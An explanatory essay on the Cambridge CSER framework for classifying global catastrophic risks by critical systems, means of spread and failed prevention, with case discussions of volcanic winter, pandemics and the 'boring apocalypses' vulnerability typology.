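# The Cambridge approach to classifying global catastrophic risk by systems and vulnerabilities

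## What counts as a global catastrophe, and why its classification matters

A global catastrophe is an event or process that does severe harm to people across most of the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, a large asteroid impact and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The academic study of these dangers is young, and researchers disagree about how to classify them. Most lists sort them by hazard, the event or process that starts the harm, so asteroids and viruses get separate entries. In 2018 researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) proposed classifying catastrophes instead by the vital systems they break, how the damage spreads around the world and how prevention fails. In the same year, three scholars in Copenhagen argued that ordinary weaknesses and small shocks could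 end as badly as a spectacular disaster, and called such outcomes "boring apocalypses".

Volcanic winter illustrates why the choice of classification matters. When a large eruption throws sulphur into the stratosphere, the sulphur forms a haze of fine acid droplets that reflects sunlight and cools the ground, sometimes for several years. The cold and hunger that follow can be classified under volcanoes or under food.

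### One volcanic winter, described twice

In a 2022 article in *Nature*, the volcanologist Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, a researcher at CSER, classified the risk from large eruptions by its source, the volcano. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, traces of old sulphur in ice cores suggest that a magnitude-seven eruption happens about once every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought. Dividing 100 by 625 gives 0.16, or roughly the pair's "one-in-six" chance for the next century. The measures they propose also focus on the volcano. Geologists can locate only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years, so Cassidy and Mani want a search for the missing volcanoes. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, so they want more instruments and a dedicated satellite. They also call for research into countering the aerosols from eruptions,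 and even into manipulating the magma beneath active volcanoes.

Florian Jehn, who studies food security at the FernUniversität in Hagen, starts from the same one-in-six figure but reaches a different conclusion. His opinion article *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* groups the eruption with nuclear war and large asteroid impacts, because all of them push particles into the upper atmosphere and block the sunlight that crops need. He adds continent-wide blackouts, which would cut yields by depriving farms of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. He wants governments to agree trade rules for such an emergency in advance, fund pilot projects on foods that need little sunlight or no fertiliser, and include events of this size in national risk assessments. The UK's National Risk Register contains 89 risks, including volcanic eruptions, but Jehn objects that its worst cases involve something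 over 1,000 deaths and do not include a global famine. He worries particularly about export bans, because even if enough food remains after a failed harvest, people may starve if nobody will sell it.

How a government frames a danger affects which experts it consults. For a volcano risk it needs volcanologists, ice-core chemists and satellite engineers, and for a food risk it needs agronomists, grain traders and trade lawyers. Shahar Avin and his colleagues, in a 2018 CSER paper reprinted in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), hoped their scheme would serve as a quick index of the disciplines to have "at the table" for a given danger. They also noticed, before Jehn, that food production without sunlight would help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. But they cautioned that a measure does not deserve priority merely because it helps against several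 dangers, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each danger also matter.

The two descriptions overlap more than their classification suggests. Cassidy and Mani point out that the world has eight times the population and over forty times the trade it had in 1815, when the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted, and that this could make it more vulnerable to a large eruption. The emphasis had moved by the time of a 2026 conference on volcanoes and society, which Cassidy helped to report on. In his write-up of the meeting, *Volcanoes, climate shocks, and the next global systemic-risk trigger*, Boyd (2026) wants people who work on volcanic risk to ask which functions of society fail after an eruption, in what order, and what keeps them running. His examples include the cold years of the 1690s, when Scotland, Finland and Norway all suffered failed harvests and very high mortality,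 though grain imports seem to have reduced the harm in Norway. Grain stocks matter as well as trade. In *Global Systemic Climate Shocks and Their Impacts on the International Food System*, a doctoral thesis on eruptions the size of Tambora's, Lynam (2025) found that swings in the price of maize were up to five times larger when grain storage was low than when it was high.

The historical record supports this way of thinking, though less firmly than the popular story of Tambora suggests. In *Volcanoes, Climate, and Society*, Büntgen, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2026) compared ice cores with tree rings for the 38 eruptions between the years 1 and 1900 that put at least six million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, roughly as much as Pinatubo did in 1991. Only 24 of the 38 coincided with a clear cooling of northern summers, by a third of a degree or more. Tambora, famous for the "year without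 a summer" in parts of Europe and North America, caused no substantial summer cooling on average across northern lands outside the tropics, though the researchers treat it as a special case because another large eruption had occurred six years earlier. Cassidy, by contrast, describes a one-degree drop in global temperatures. Sulphur output is therefore not a reliable guide to cooling, nor is cooling a reliable guide to hunger. Büntgen and colleagues warn that climate and human behaviour are so complex that it is difficult to attribute distant social upheavals to a volcano at all. That is a reason both to study how societies respond and to distrust simple accounts in which an eruption leads to famine and then revolt.

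The example also favours the food description because nobody can yet prevent an eruption, so governments can mostly only limit its effects. But states can dismantle nuclear warheads, and it may be possible to deflect an asteroid. In those cases there is a good argument for classifying by hazard, since preventing a war protects people more surely than limiting its effects.

### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

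*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of loss of life and well-being on a global scale. A common threshold is the death of at least 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people today. Sundaram and Mani (2025) trace this threshold to a 2016 report from the Global Challenges Foundation and call it arbitrary in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

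The threshold for a global catastrophe determines how many past cases there are to learn from. Sundaram and Mani give a lower count of 7 million Covid-19 deaths and a higher one of up to 20 million. The higher count passes the threshold of 10 million deaths but is far below 10% of humanity. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at most about 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death probably meets the 10% threshold, and so might a much-disputed collapse in human numbers around the eruption of Toba in the late Pleistocene. With so few cases, we cannot estimate the frequency of global catastrophes from past events, whereas insurers can do this for house fires.

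Tambora fell far short of the marker. It killed an estimated 100,000 people locally, about 0.01% of a world population of roughly a billion. Deaths from the famine and disease that followed would have had to bring the total to 100 million to reach the marker. Anyone who argues that an eruption of the same size could be a global catastrophe today must therefore rely on some feature of the modern world that has changed since 1815, such as its trade or its dependence on distant harvests. Cassidy and Mani's warning relies on such changes too, because the one-in-six figure is the chance of the eruption and does not include its effects on the world.

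*Existential risk*, in the standard sense Bostrom gave the term in 2002, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Extinction* means that no humans remain. *Collapse* means the breakdown of the institutions and supplies that most people depend on for their living, and it need not be permanent. If hundreds of millions of people died in a collapse but the survivors' descendants rebuilt, that would be a global catastrophe but, on most definitions, not an existential one. Existential risks are the extreme part of global catastrophic risk. Because the boundary between the two depends on whether people could recover, whether a collapse would be permanent is one of the more consequential disputes in the field.

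Mixing up these terms makes compatible estimates seem to conflict. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century at about 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani compare this with Cassidy and Mani's 1 in 6 and report the criticism that estimates like Ord's are far too low and lead funders to neglect volcanoes. But Ord estimated the chance that a volcano causes extinction or permanent ruin, while Cassidy and Mani estimated the chance that a magnitude-seven eruption occurs, so both could be right. The estimates would conflict only if eruptions of that size often ended civilisation permanently, and no eruption in recorded history has done so.

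### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The vocabulary for the gap between an eruption and its consequences comes from disaster studies, the field that examines earthquakes, floods and the ways in which societies cope with them. A *hazard* is the event or process that starts the harm. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a society or system that makes a given hazard do more damage. *Exposure* means the points at which the hazard meets the vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carried the three terms over to existential risk and wrote the relation as a product:

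Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Their example, in the text that Beard and Hobson reprint, is an earthquake. A strong tremor is a hazard, but it creates a risk only if a place is both vulnerable, meaning its buildings or institutions would give way in a tremor of that strength, and exposed, meaning it lies in an earthquake zone. A strong tremor under an empty desert kills nobody, and a city of brittle brick far from any fault is vulnerable but unlikely to be hit by an earthquake. The formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero, and halving any one halves the risk. They use the formula to organise their thinking and put no numbers into it. It implies that a government that cannot reduce the hazard can still lower the risk by reducing vulnerability or exposure.

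In a volcanic winter, the hazard is the sulphur haze and the cold beneath it. Exposure depends on which farming regions lie under the haze and whether the cold arrives in their growing season. Vulnerabilities include low grain stocks and reliance on a few exporting countries that may close their borders. Liu and colleagues accept that the approach is limited because some hazards could be so large that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter. Their extreme case is a physics experiment that alters the Earth's surroundings. The schools of thought disagree less about vocabulary than about how many dangers are of that kind, and above all whether advanced AI is one.

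Disaster policy had moved in this direction before either of the 2018 papers. In 2015, 187 United Nations member states adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which considers the human factors behind vulnerability and resilience as well as natural forces. Avin and colleagues took it as a model, with reservations. Its drafters had natural rather than technological disasters in mind. Customary disaster policy also relies on recovery, compensation and building back better, none of which helps much when there is little time to react and no second chance.

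Sundaram and Mani find that institutions still govern global catastrophic risks mostly hazard by hazard. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, covers germ weapons whether an attack is small or threatens everyone. They draw on a survey by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, two CSER researchers, who found that governance of the drivers and vulnerabilities behind catastrophes is much less orderly than governance of the hazards themselves. There is a good reason for some of this difference, since diplomats can write a treaty against a class of weapon and inspectors can look for it, but it is far from obvious who would sign a treaty against low grain stocks or what it would forbid. Even so, the classification a researcher chooses determines whether anyone is responsible for the problem the researcher finds.

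### Cambridge, Oxford and the Bay Area

Three groups of researchers have shaped the argument. CSER, which Sundaram and Mani date to 2011, is the University of Cambridge centre where the approach of sorting catastrophes by systems and vulnerabilities is based. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2005 under Bostrom, and its members did much to establish the ranking of hazards by the threat they pose to humanity's long-term future. It closed in April 2024. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The third group is a looser set of organisations around San Francisco, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose main concern is misalignment, when an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend.

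The worry about AI is older than the university centres. Beard and Hobson, who edited their anthology at CSER, write that transhumanists were the first to bring together separate fears of catastrophe, around the turn of the century. Transhumanists hope that technology will carry humans beyond their biological limits, and they feared that uncontrolled AI would destroy both that hope and humanity. The editors think the field still arguably gives too much attention to hazards from technologies that many of its members want to see built. They are one party to this dispute, and their view does not show that those members are wrong about the hazards.

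The two founding texts of the Cambridge approach both appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2018. Avin wrote the paper on critical systems with five co-authors at or around CSER: Bonnie Wintle, Julius Weitzdörfer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, William Sutherland and the astronomer Martin Rees. Beard and Hobson credit it with supplying the framework for much of the centre's later research. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who were then at the University of Copenhagen, wrote the paper on boring apocalypses from the perspective of law and policy. They presented their work at CSER's first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, and the paper was published in April 2018 in a special issue, edited by Adrian Currie, that drew many of its papers from the conference. CSER's 2024 anthology prints the two as neighbouring chapters.

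"Cambridge" therefore describes a tendency in the research and doesn't reliably indicate where a researcher works. Mani, who argued for more seismometers and a volcano satellite, works at CSER in Cambridge, while Jehn, who would rather secure the food supply, works in Hagen.

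## The Cambridge framework: critical systems, global spread and failed prevention

Before 2018, research on global catastrophe mostly followed one danger at a time, from its trigger to mass deaths. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, the *Futures* paper behind the Cambridge approach, Avin, Wintle and colleagues valued that work but found it too narrow, because each danger tended to be studied within a single discipline and nobody had a method for assembling an overall view. They divided every scenario into three parts: the system that breaks, the way the damage spreads and the failure of prevention.

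Sundaram and Mani follow a history by Beard and Torres that divides research on existential risk into three overlapping waves. Scientists worried about the uses of their own discoveries, above all the atomic bomb, led the first wave, and they usually started from a single event and worked out what would follow. Philosophers such as Bostrom led the second. Researchers in the third wave come from many disciplines and look for the causes of catastrophe in highly connected systems. The 2018 paper shares the aims of the third wave, although its opening example still follows a single chain of events from an asteroid impact to famine. Its new contribution is to divide that chain into separate parts, which researchers can compare with the parts of other disasters.

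### Critical systems

Avin and colleagues define a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The phrase "in its current form" makes the definition much broader. Farms, ports and hospitals can all be critical systems, because if they failed worldwide and a few hundred million people lived on in villages, humanity would have survived, but in a very different form. The definition includes a limit because every system can absorb some disturbance, such as one country's bad harvest.

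The paper divides critical systems into seven groups, arranged from the bottom up. The physical group is the lowest and covers the basic conditions for life. Biogeochemical systems, such as the global cycles of water, carbon and sulphur, come next. The next three groups are cells, anatomical systems (the body's organs and tissues) and whole organisms. Ecological systems follow, and the top group is sociotechnological systems, which include food supply, health care and the networks that deliver water and electricity.

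The groups form a hierarchy because each level relies on the levels beneath it. A hospital needs living staff, the staff need working lungs, and lungs need working cells. A failure low in the hierarchy, such as a poison that stops cells from using oxygen, can therefore kill people directly, however well their society functions. Failures near the top usually kill indirectly. Modern farming and medicine sustain the current population and help it withstand shocks, so if they broke down, billions of healthy people would lose what keeps them alive. Avin and colleagues add that the effects of such a breakdown, such as social unrest or a long loss of water and electricity, could do more harm than the original disturbance.

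Lower levels also depend on higher ones, which a ladder of levels does not capture well. Plants and plankton help to regulate the carbon cycle, and fertiliser from farms disturbs the nitrogen cycle, so damage near the top can reach the bottom and come back. Avin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They aimed for as little overlap between categories as possible but accept that some remains. Ocean acidity, for instance, affects the stability of ecosystems and is linked to the water, carbon and sulphur cycles, so a researcher could reasonably place it in more than one category.

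Avin and colleagues built their list of critical systems on research into planetary boundaries. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits on how far people could safely disturb the processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, and a team led by Will Steffen revised the limits in 2015. Many of those processes reappear in the list's biogeochemical group. Avin and colleagues extended safe limits to systems ranging from cells to power grids, and hoped that specialists would eventually set safe operating bounds for each critical system.

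A safe limit is much easier to set for the atmosphere than for a society. Rockström's team could propose 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide as a boundary for the climate because its concentration is a single quantity with a long record of measurements. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a health service or for a state's ability to keep order. The 2018 paper sets no limit for any system, which makes it hard to say how close a system is to failure, or to agree afterwards that it has failed.

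Avin and colleagues suggested that past collapses could help researchers identify critical systems and the links between them, and gave Easter Island as an example. In their account, taken from a short 2006 article in *Nature*, the islanders cut down too many palms for canoes, which degraded the ecosystem and then caused the food system to fail. Many archaeologists now think instead that the islanders adapted to the loss of their trees and that their numbers fell steeply only after Europeans arrived, mainly because of imported diseases and nineteenth-century slave raids. If they are right, the case belongs elsewhere in the paper's own scheme, because the main causes would be infection and shipping, and the islanders' overuse of palms would matter much less.

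Easter Island only illustrates the framework, which does not depend on it. But the dispute weakens the suggestion that researchers can identify critical systems from the historical record, because they first have to agree on what happened.

### How a local failure becomes global

Most failures of critical systems stay local. A regional crop failure can be terrible for the people there, but it falls far short of a global catastrophe as long as other regions still have harvests. Avin and colleagues therefore analyse the means of spread separately from the system that breaks. They distinguish natural processes that work on a global scale, human networks, and replicators, which copy themselves or induce others to copy them.

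Some natural events, such as the impact of a massive enough asteroid, affect the whole planet directly. Winds and ocean currents can also carry dust and toxins long distances. Human networks include airports and other transport hubs, digital communications and the exchange of ideas. A cyberattack could move through digital networks to shut down health and security systems, and could interrupt utilities and the supply of raw materials by disabling power plants and mines. Replicators may be biological, like a bacterium or the mosquito that carries it. They may also be digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like an ideology whose followers try to recruit others.

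Replicators deserve a separate category because they make up for dilution by producing more of themselves as they spread. If a factory releases a fixed amount of a toxin and the wind spreads it over an area a thousand times larger, the average concentration falls to a thousandth. Most natural dispersal dilutes the danger in this way, so only an enormous release stays harmful across the world. An infection that started with one person and doubled its total number of cases at every step would reach about 8.6 billion cases, more than the world's population, after 33 steps. Real epidemics slow down well before that, as people become immune or stay at home, but this kind of growth is why a very small release can threaten everyone.

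The worst cases combine several means of spread. Avin and colleagues imagine a virus that infects many species of fish and travels on ocean currents. Such a virus would spread much faster than either a virus in still water or a toxin in the same current. A modern pandemic combines a biological replicator with air travel. Each combination can also be interrupted at more than one point. For example, a government that cannot stop a virus from replicating can still close airports.

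Avin and colleagues also count the worldwide sharing of ideas, designs and manufacturing capabilities as a means of spread, though it fits the category less neatly. Their example is do-it-yourself biology, in which amateurs work with living organisms outside established laboratories. An accidental or malicious release of a home-made pathogen could start a catastrophe, as could one country's decision to cool the climate artificially on its own. In these cases the ability to start a disaster spreads online, but the pathogen itself still has to travel from person to person. Unlike air travel, which helps a catastrophe reach more places, shared designs increase the number of places where one could start. The scheme puts both under spread, although they call for different policies.

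### Failures of prevention

In this framework, a catastrophe also requires people to have failed to prevent or limit it. Avin and colleagues sort these failures into four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and supra-institutional, which covers relations between institutions and between states. Short-term thinking and a narrow focus affect how individuals and organisations perceive risk. At the supra-institutional level, unresolved political conflicts and rival ideas of justice make it harder for countries to cooperate and to agree who should pay. Avin and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that its categories are mutually exclusive. They use it to show where prevention is fragile and to bring in psychologists, lawyers, economists and political scientists, whom discussions among natural scientists tend to leave out.

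Avin and colleagues' example of failed prevention is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Disaster researchers call such an event "natech" because a natural hazard sets off a technological one. Avin and colleagues focus on regulatory failures long before the tsunami. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also promoted nuclear technology, and staff moved between the industry and its regulator. Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning its shared assumptions, weakened oversight further. A regulator in that position has little reason to demand expensive precautions against an unlikely flood.

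Avin and colleagues conclude that the arrangement was "destined" to produce conflicts of interest and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. That is plausible, but easier to say after an accident than before one, and we cannot infer from a single accident how often such arrangements end in disaster. Fukushima was also a local event, but it shows how failures at different levels can reinforce each other. Individual bias did more damage inside an institution whose incentives rewarded it, so training engineers to think more carefully about floods would probably not have been enough.

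### An asteroid and two pandemics

For a large asteroid, for example, the critical system is food, the means of spread is a cloud of dust that circles the globe, and the failure of prevention is that nobody had the technology to deflect the object. The dust blocks sunlight for long enough to bring down food production in a way that people cannot overcome. The assessment of prevention can change as technology develops. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and altered its orbit around a larger one, so deflection is no longer purely theoretical. However, Avin and colleagues had in mind bodies as large as 10 kilometres across, which are far harder to move.

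Pandemics show why the scheme needs all three parts. Avin and colleagues compare a pandemic that begins because a government spent too little on monitoring disease in animals with one that begins when a pathogen accidentally escapes from a laboratory. Both undermine the same critical systems, including the body's anatomical systems, and spread by the same means, so they differ only in how prevention failed.

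| | Asteroid impact | Pandemic after a laboratory accident | Pandemic after poor veterinary surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Food supply, through the loss of sunlight | Anatomical systems, among others | Anatomical systems, among others |
| Global spread | Dust in the atmosphere | A biological replicator, helped by human networks, air and water | A biological replicator, helped by human networks, air and water |
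| Failed prevention | No means of deflecting the asteroid | Lack of skill or poor judgement of risk; bad incentives, too few staff or too little money; weak outside monitoring and enforcement | Underinvestment in monitoring animal disease |

For the laboratory accident, Avin and colleagues trace failures from the individual level upwards. A technician may lack skill or underestimate a danger. The laboratory may have poor incentives or too few staff, and there may be no outside body checking on it or enforcing the rules. They do not break down the veterinary case this way, but the same approach could apply. A farmer might hesitate to report sick animals for fear of losing the herd, a ministry might cut the budget for field vets, and neighbouring states might have no agreement to share what they find.

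How a pandemic starts matters for policy because stricter laboratory inspections won't detect a new virus on a pig farm. Once the virus is spreading between cities, however, a pandemic from either source needs much the same tests, hospitals and limits on contact. The analysis of failed prevention is therefore most useful to people trying to stop a pandemic from starting, and the analysis of systems and spread to people managing one.

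This part of the scheme is also the hardest to fill in with confidence. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from animals or a laboratory, so nobody can say with certainty which column it belongs in.

### Eight dangers and six remedies on a grid

Avin and colleagues combined critical systems and means of spread in a table, and placed eight hypothetical scenarios in it: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised artificial intelligence and a geoengineering termination shock, which is the rapid warming that could follow if people suddenly stopped a programme of artificial cooling. The authors chose familiar scenarios that they considered plausible, with both natural and human causes, and they describe the selection as far from comprehensive.

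Each cell of the table stands for a critical system that could fail worldwide through a particular means of spread, and each letter in a cell marks a scenario that could cause that failure. Natural pandemic appears in the cells that pair anatomical systems with biological replicators, human networks, and dispersal by air and water. Ecosystem collapse appears at many levels, including the biogeochemical, anatomical, ecological and sociotechnological groups. A cell's colour shows how many scenarios it contains: grey for none, light pink for one, dark pink for two, and red for three or more.

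The colour of a cell shows how many of the eight scenarios fall in it, not how dangerous they are, so it depends on which scenarios were chosen. Three of the eight block out the sun. If the list had included three kinds of cyberattack instead, a different part of the table would be red. The count also doesn't account for probability. If three scenarios each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one happening would be about 3 in 10,000. A single scenario with a 1 in 100 chance would be more than thirty times as likely, yet its cell would be light pink.

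A companion table applies the same grid to six ways of reducing risk: asteroid deflection, more resilient digital systems, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. Grey means that none of the six addresses a cell, and darker green means that more of them do. The most practical use of the tables is probably to compare them, since a cell that is red in the first and grey in the second would mark a shared weakness that none of the six measures covers.

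Green cells need more careful interpretation. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament would both help protect harvests from a loss of sunlight, so they count towards covering that weakness, but neither would help if a volcano blocked the sun. A cell can therefore look well covered when only one of its strategies, producing food without photosynthesis, would work whatever the cause.

### Why three disasters converge on food

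The framework's best-known result is that asteroids, eruptions and nuclear war could all threaten the food supply in a similar way. Avin and colleagues use it as their main example of how the tables could change priorities. The three disasters start very differently, but dust from an asteroid impact or soot from burning cities could block sunlight much as volcanic sulphur does. Harvests would then fail in many regions at once, so countries could not make up for their losses by buying food from elsewhere, as they usually do after a regional failure. Mass starvation could follow when stocks ran out.

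Foods that need little or no sunlight would therefore help after any of the three. Avin and colleagues cite work by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce on how to produce them, for instance by growing mushrooms on dead wood. They argue that such foods may deserve more attention than they would get if different experts handled each danger, but not that they should replace disarmament or deflection.

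How much more attention a system deserves when several catastrophes would damage it depends on how likely each one is. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the chance of a sun-blocking catastrophe this century were 1 in 100 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from an eruption and 1 in 10,000 from an asteroid. The total would be about 1.11 in 100, so a food programme that worked after all three would address a risk only 11% larger than one that worked only after nuclear war. If the three chances were equal, it would address a risk three times as large. The argument from convergence is therefore stronger the closer the dangers are to being equally likely. Avin and colleagues warn that probability matters but give no probabilities, so their tables don't show how strong the argument is.

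The same remedy might also work better after one disaster than after another. A large eruption would leave most of the world's power stations, ports and governments standing, but a nuclear war between major powers might not. A plan to make protein from natural gas in factories therefore looks sensible after an eruption but doubtful after such a war. Estimates of the scale of famine after a nuclear war also depend on disputed climate and crop models. All three disasters would cause food systems to fail, but a planner also needs to know what else would have failed.

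### Three uses, and what the grid leaves out

Avin and colleagues propose three uses for the grid, the first of which is setting priorities. Besides food, they think it draws attention to the spread of dangerous technologies, the protection of vital digital systems from error and attack, and how societies would function if a pandemic forced people to limit contact. The pandemic question became urgent two years later. The paper's republication as Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, included a note that the text was written several years before Covid-19 and had not been changed. Avin and colleagues deserve some credit for foresight, but pandemics were already on most lists of global dangers, and a list organised by hazard could have prompted the same question.

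The second use is as an index of disciplines to consult, which might save time if a team had to form quickly while a danger was unfolding. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that disciplines and systems do not match neatly, so the index would give only a first list of names for the team.

The third use is to search for dangers that nobody has thought of. Seven groups of systems, three broad means of spread and four levels of failed prevention give 84 basic combinations (7 × 3 × 4). Real scenarios can involve several entries of each kind, and allowing any non-empty selection raises the number to 13,335 (127 × 7 × 15). Working through the less familiar combinations could reveal a danger that no single discipline would notice. Most will be uninteresting, though, and some may have no plausible scenario. A researcher still has to supply a mechanism and some evidence. Avin and colleagues concede that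 even an exhaustive search would not guarantee against "black swans", events that lie outside everyone's expectations.

The search would also be incomplete for now, because the authors never tabulated failures of prevention. They explain that these failures divide scenarios more finely than the first table does. Its single entry for a natural pandemic would have to split into poor veterinary surveillance, laboratory accidents and many other routes, each with its own combination of failures. That is a fair reason to postpone the work, but it leaves the published tables without the part of the scheme that covers human decisions. The split would also put laboratory escapes under "natural pandemic", which is an odd label for them.

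Such a table also can't show order or timing. It can record that an eruption threatens both crops and trade, but not whether the loss of crops leads governments to close their borders or the two happen independently. Avin and colleagues want research to focus on cascades that cross between nature, technology and society, but readers of the table would have to work out each cascade themselves.

*Taking stock of systems for organizing existential and global catastrophic risks*, an article in *Global Policy*, distinguishes schemes that sort risks by their consequences, by their sources, and by the way they develop and interact with weaknesses in human systems. According to the article, sorting by consequences helps governments set priorities, and sorting by source helps them prevent and mitigate risks. Sorting by how risks develop also covers response and resilience, and shows at which stage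 of a disaster each kind of policy applies. The Cambridge framework mostly belongs to this last kind, although the first of its intended uses is setting priorities. If the article is right, the framework's tables should be better at suggesting remedies than at ranking them. The absence of probabilities from the grid also suggests this.

### The proposed repository

Avin and colleagues wanted experts to keep updating the classification as knowledge and technology changed. Specialists in critical systems, means of spread and methods of prevention would each write short summaries with pointers to the evidence. The summaries would go into a central repository, where editors with knowledge of several fields would make the language consistent, coordinate the work and make sure contributors received credit. Avin and colleagues modelled this arrangement on the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*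 and the *Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law*, which scholars maintain collectively. They also suggested horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of change, to find material for updates.

It is not clear that anyone built the proposed repository. The 2024 reprint repeats the plan and mentions no working version, but this is weak evidence because the editors left the 2018 text unchanged. Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER, describe a network that the centre set up with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance to connect academics and policymakers who work on catastrophic risk. The network would help with the repository's second intended use, finding the right people, but it is not an edited and classified body of evidence.

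An expert-run repository would also depend on which experts it recruited. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database of academic publications for the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" up to 2024 and found 455 and 131 documents respectively. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the literature, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. The search misses much relevant work, including reports outside academic journals and research on food or disease that uses neither term. Even so, a repository that recruited only people who call their subject global catastrophic risk would include very few specialists in the places where a failed harvest would probably kill people first.

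## The "boring apocalypses" paper: vulnerability and exposure as causes

Most of the eight scenarios in the Cambridge grid begin with something dramatic, such as an asteroid, an eruption or a war. Liu and colleagues doubted that a catastrophe needs such a beginning. They accepted Bostrom's definition of existential risk but thought researchers had explored too few of the routes to an existential catastrophe. In their view, ordinary weaknesses and small shocks might combine to cause one over decades.

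### Sufficient but not necessary

Liu and colleagues call a hazard "existential" if it could cause the worst outcome by itself, as a global nuclear war might. Their central claim is that an existential hazard is enough to cause an existential outcome, but such an outcome can also happen without one. Similarly, a fall from a tenth-floor window is nearly always fatal, but most people die of other causes, so barring every high window in a city would hardly change its death rate.

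The claim would be true even if there were only one slow route to extinction, with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Policy depends on a stronger claim, that the slow routes account for a large share of the total risk, and Liu and colleagues are more cautious about this one. They write that other routes have a "potentially higher probability" and that boring apocalypses "may well prove" the more endemic problem, but they estimate no probabilities. They think the field has correctly identified a core group of hazards that would each be enough to cause extinction, and they want it to study vulnerabilities as well.

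### Where the word "existential" goes

Liu and colleagues write their product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure in several versions, moving the word "existential" from one factor to another:

Existential Risk = Existential Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential Risk = Hazard × Existential Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential Exposure

The first version covers extreme hazards against which prevention is the only useful policy. In the second, an unremarkable event would be enough, such as an ordinary crop disease in a world that grew a single variety of wheat. In the third, the weakness may be modest but nearly everyone is exposed to it, as they would be if almost every computer contained the same slightly faulty chip. The last two are joined by "and/or", so a society could have both problems.

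Every version of a boring apocalypse still involves a hazard, because even a very weak system needs a trigger. The trigger may be an event so minor that nobody notices it, and Liu and colleagues think it would probably consist of many such events. Vulnerability can therefore be the main cause, whereas researchers had mostly treated it as an aggravating factor that might decide whether people survived a huge hazard in a borderline case.

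Minor shocks happen almost every week. If any of them could end civilisation, the risk would depend almost entirely on vulnerability and exposure, but a society that weak would have collapsed long ago. The second and third versions, which allow the hazard to be this small, therefore make sense only if the weakness is partial, recent or growing, so that the world survives most small shocks but might not survive all of them.

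### Omission, negligence and intention

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. *Ontological* vulnerabilities come with being human, such as needing a regular supply of food, water and air, or having a body that works only under the present laws of physics. Policy can do little about these, so the category mainly serves to set them aside. *Passive* vulnerabilities exist because nobody acted, and *active* ones are by-products of what people do. *Intentional* vulnerabilities are weaknesses that somebody knowingly maintains for a purpose.

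They also divide the passive and active types into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure. Institutional ones come from poor direction and coordination at the top, and cultural ones from the habits and beliefs of the wider public.

| | Passive: nobody acted | Active: a by-product of action |
|---|---|---|
| Built | No asteroid defence, although the technology exists | Staple-crop monocultures, which an engineered disease could devastate |
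| Institutional | No effective global organisation for managing crises | Bureaucratic interests that block cooperation against known dangers |
| Cultural | A public that dismisses disaster scenarios | Distrust of the authorities, which hampers the response to a disaster |

The passive, active and intentional types of vulnerability each have a parallel in law. A passive vulnerability resembles an omission, which is a failure to act. An active one resembles negligence, which is acting without proper care to prevent foreseeable harm. An intentional one resembles intention, which is acting with the known purpose of bringing about a consequence.

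Launch-on-warning nuclear postures are the clearest example of the intentional type. A state with this posture is ready to fire its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. The sensors can be wrong, and the United States concentrates the authority to launch at the top, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Planners accept some of this danger to maintain readiness and deterrence. Liu and colleagues cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody.

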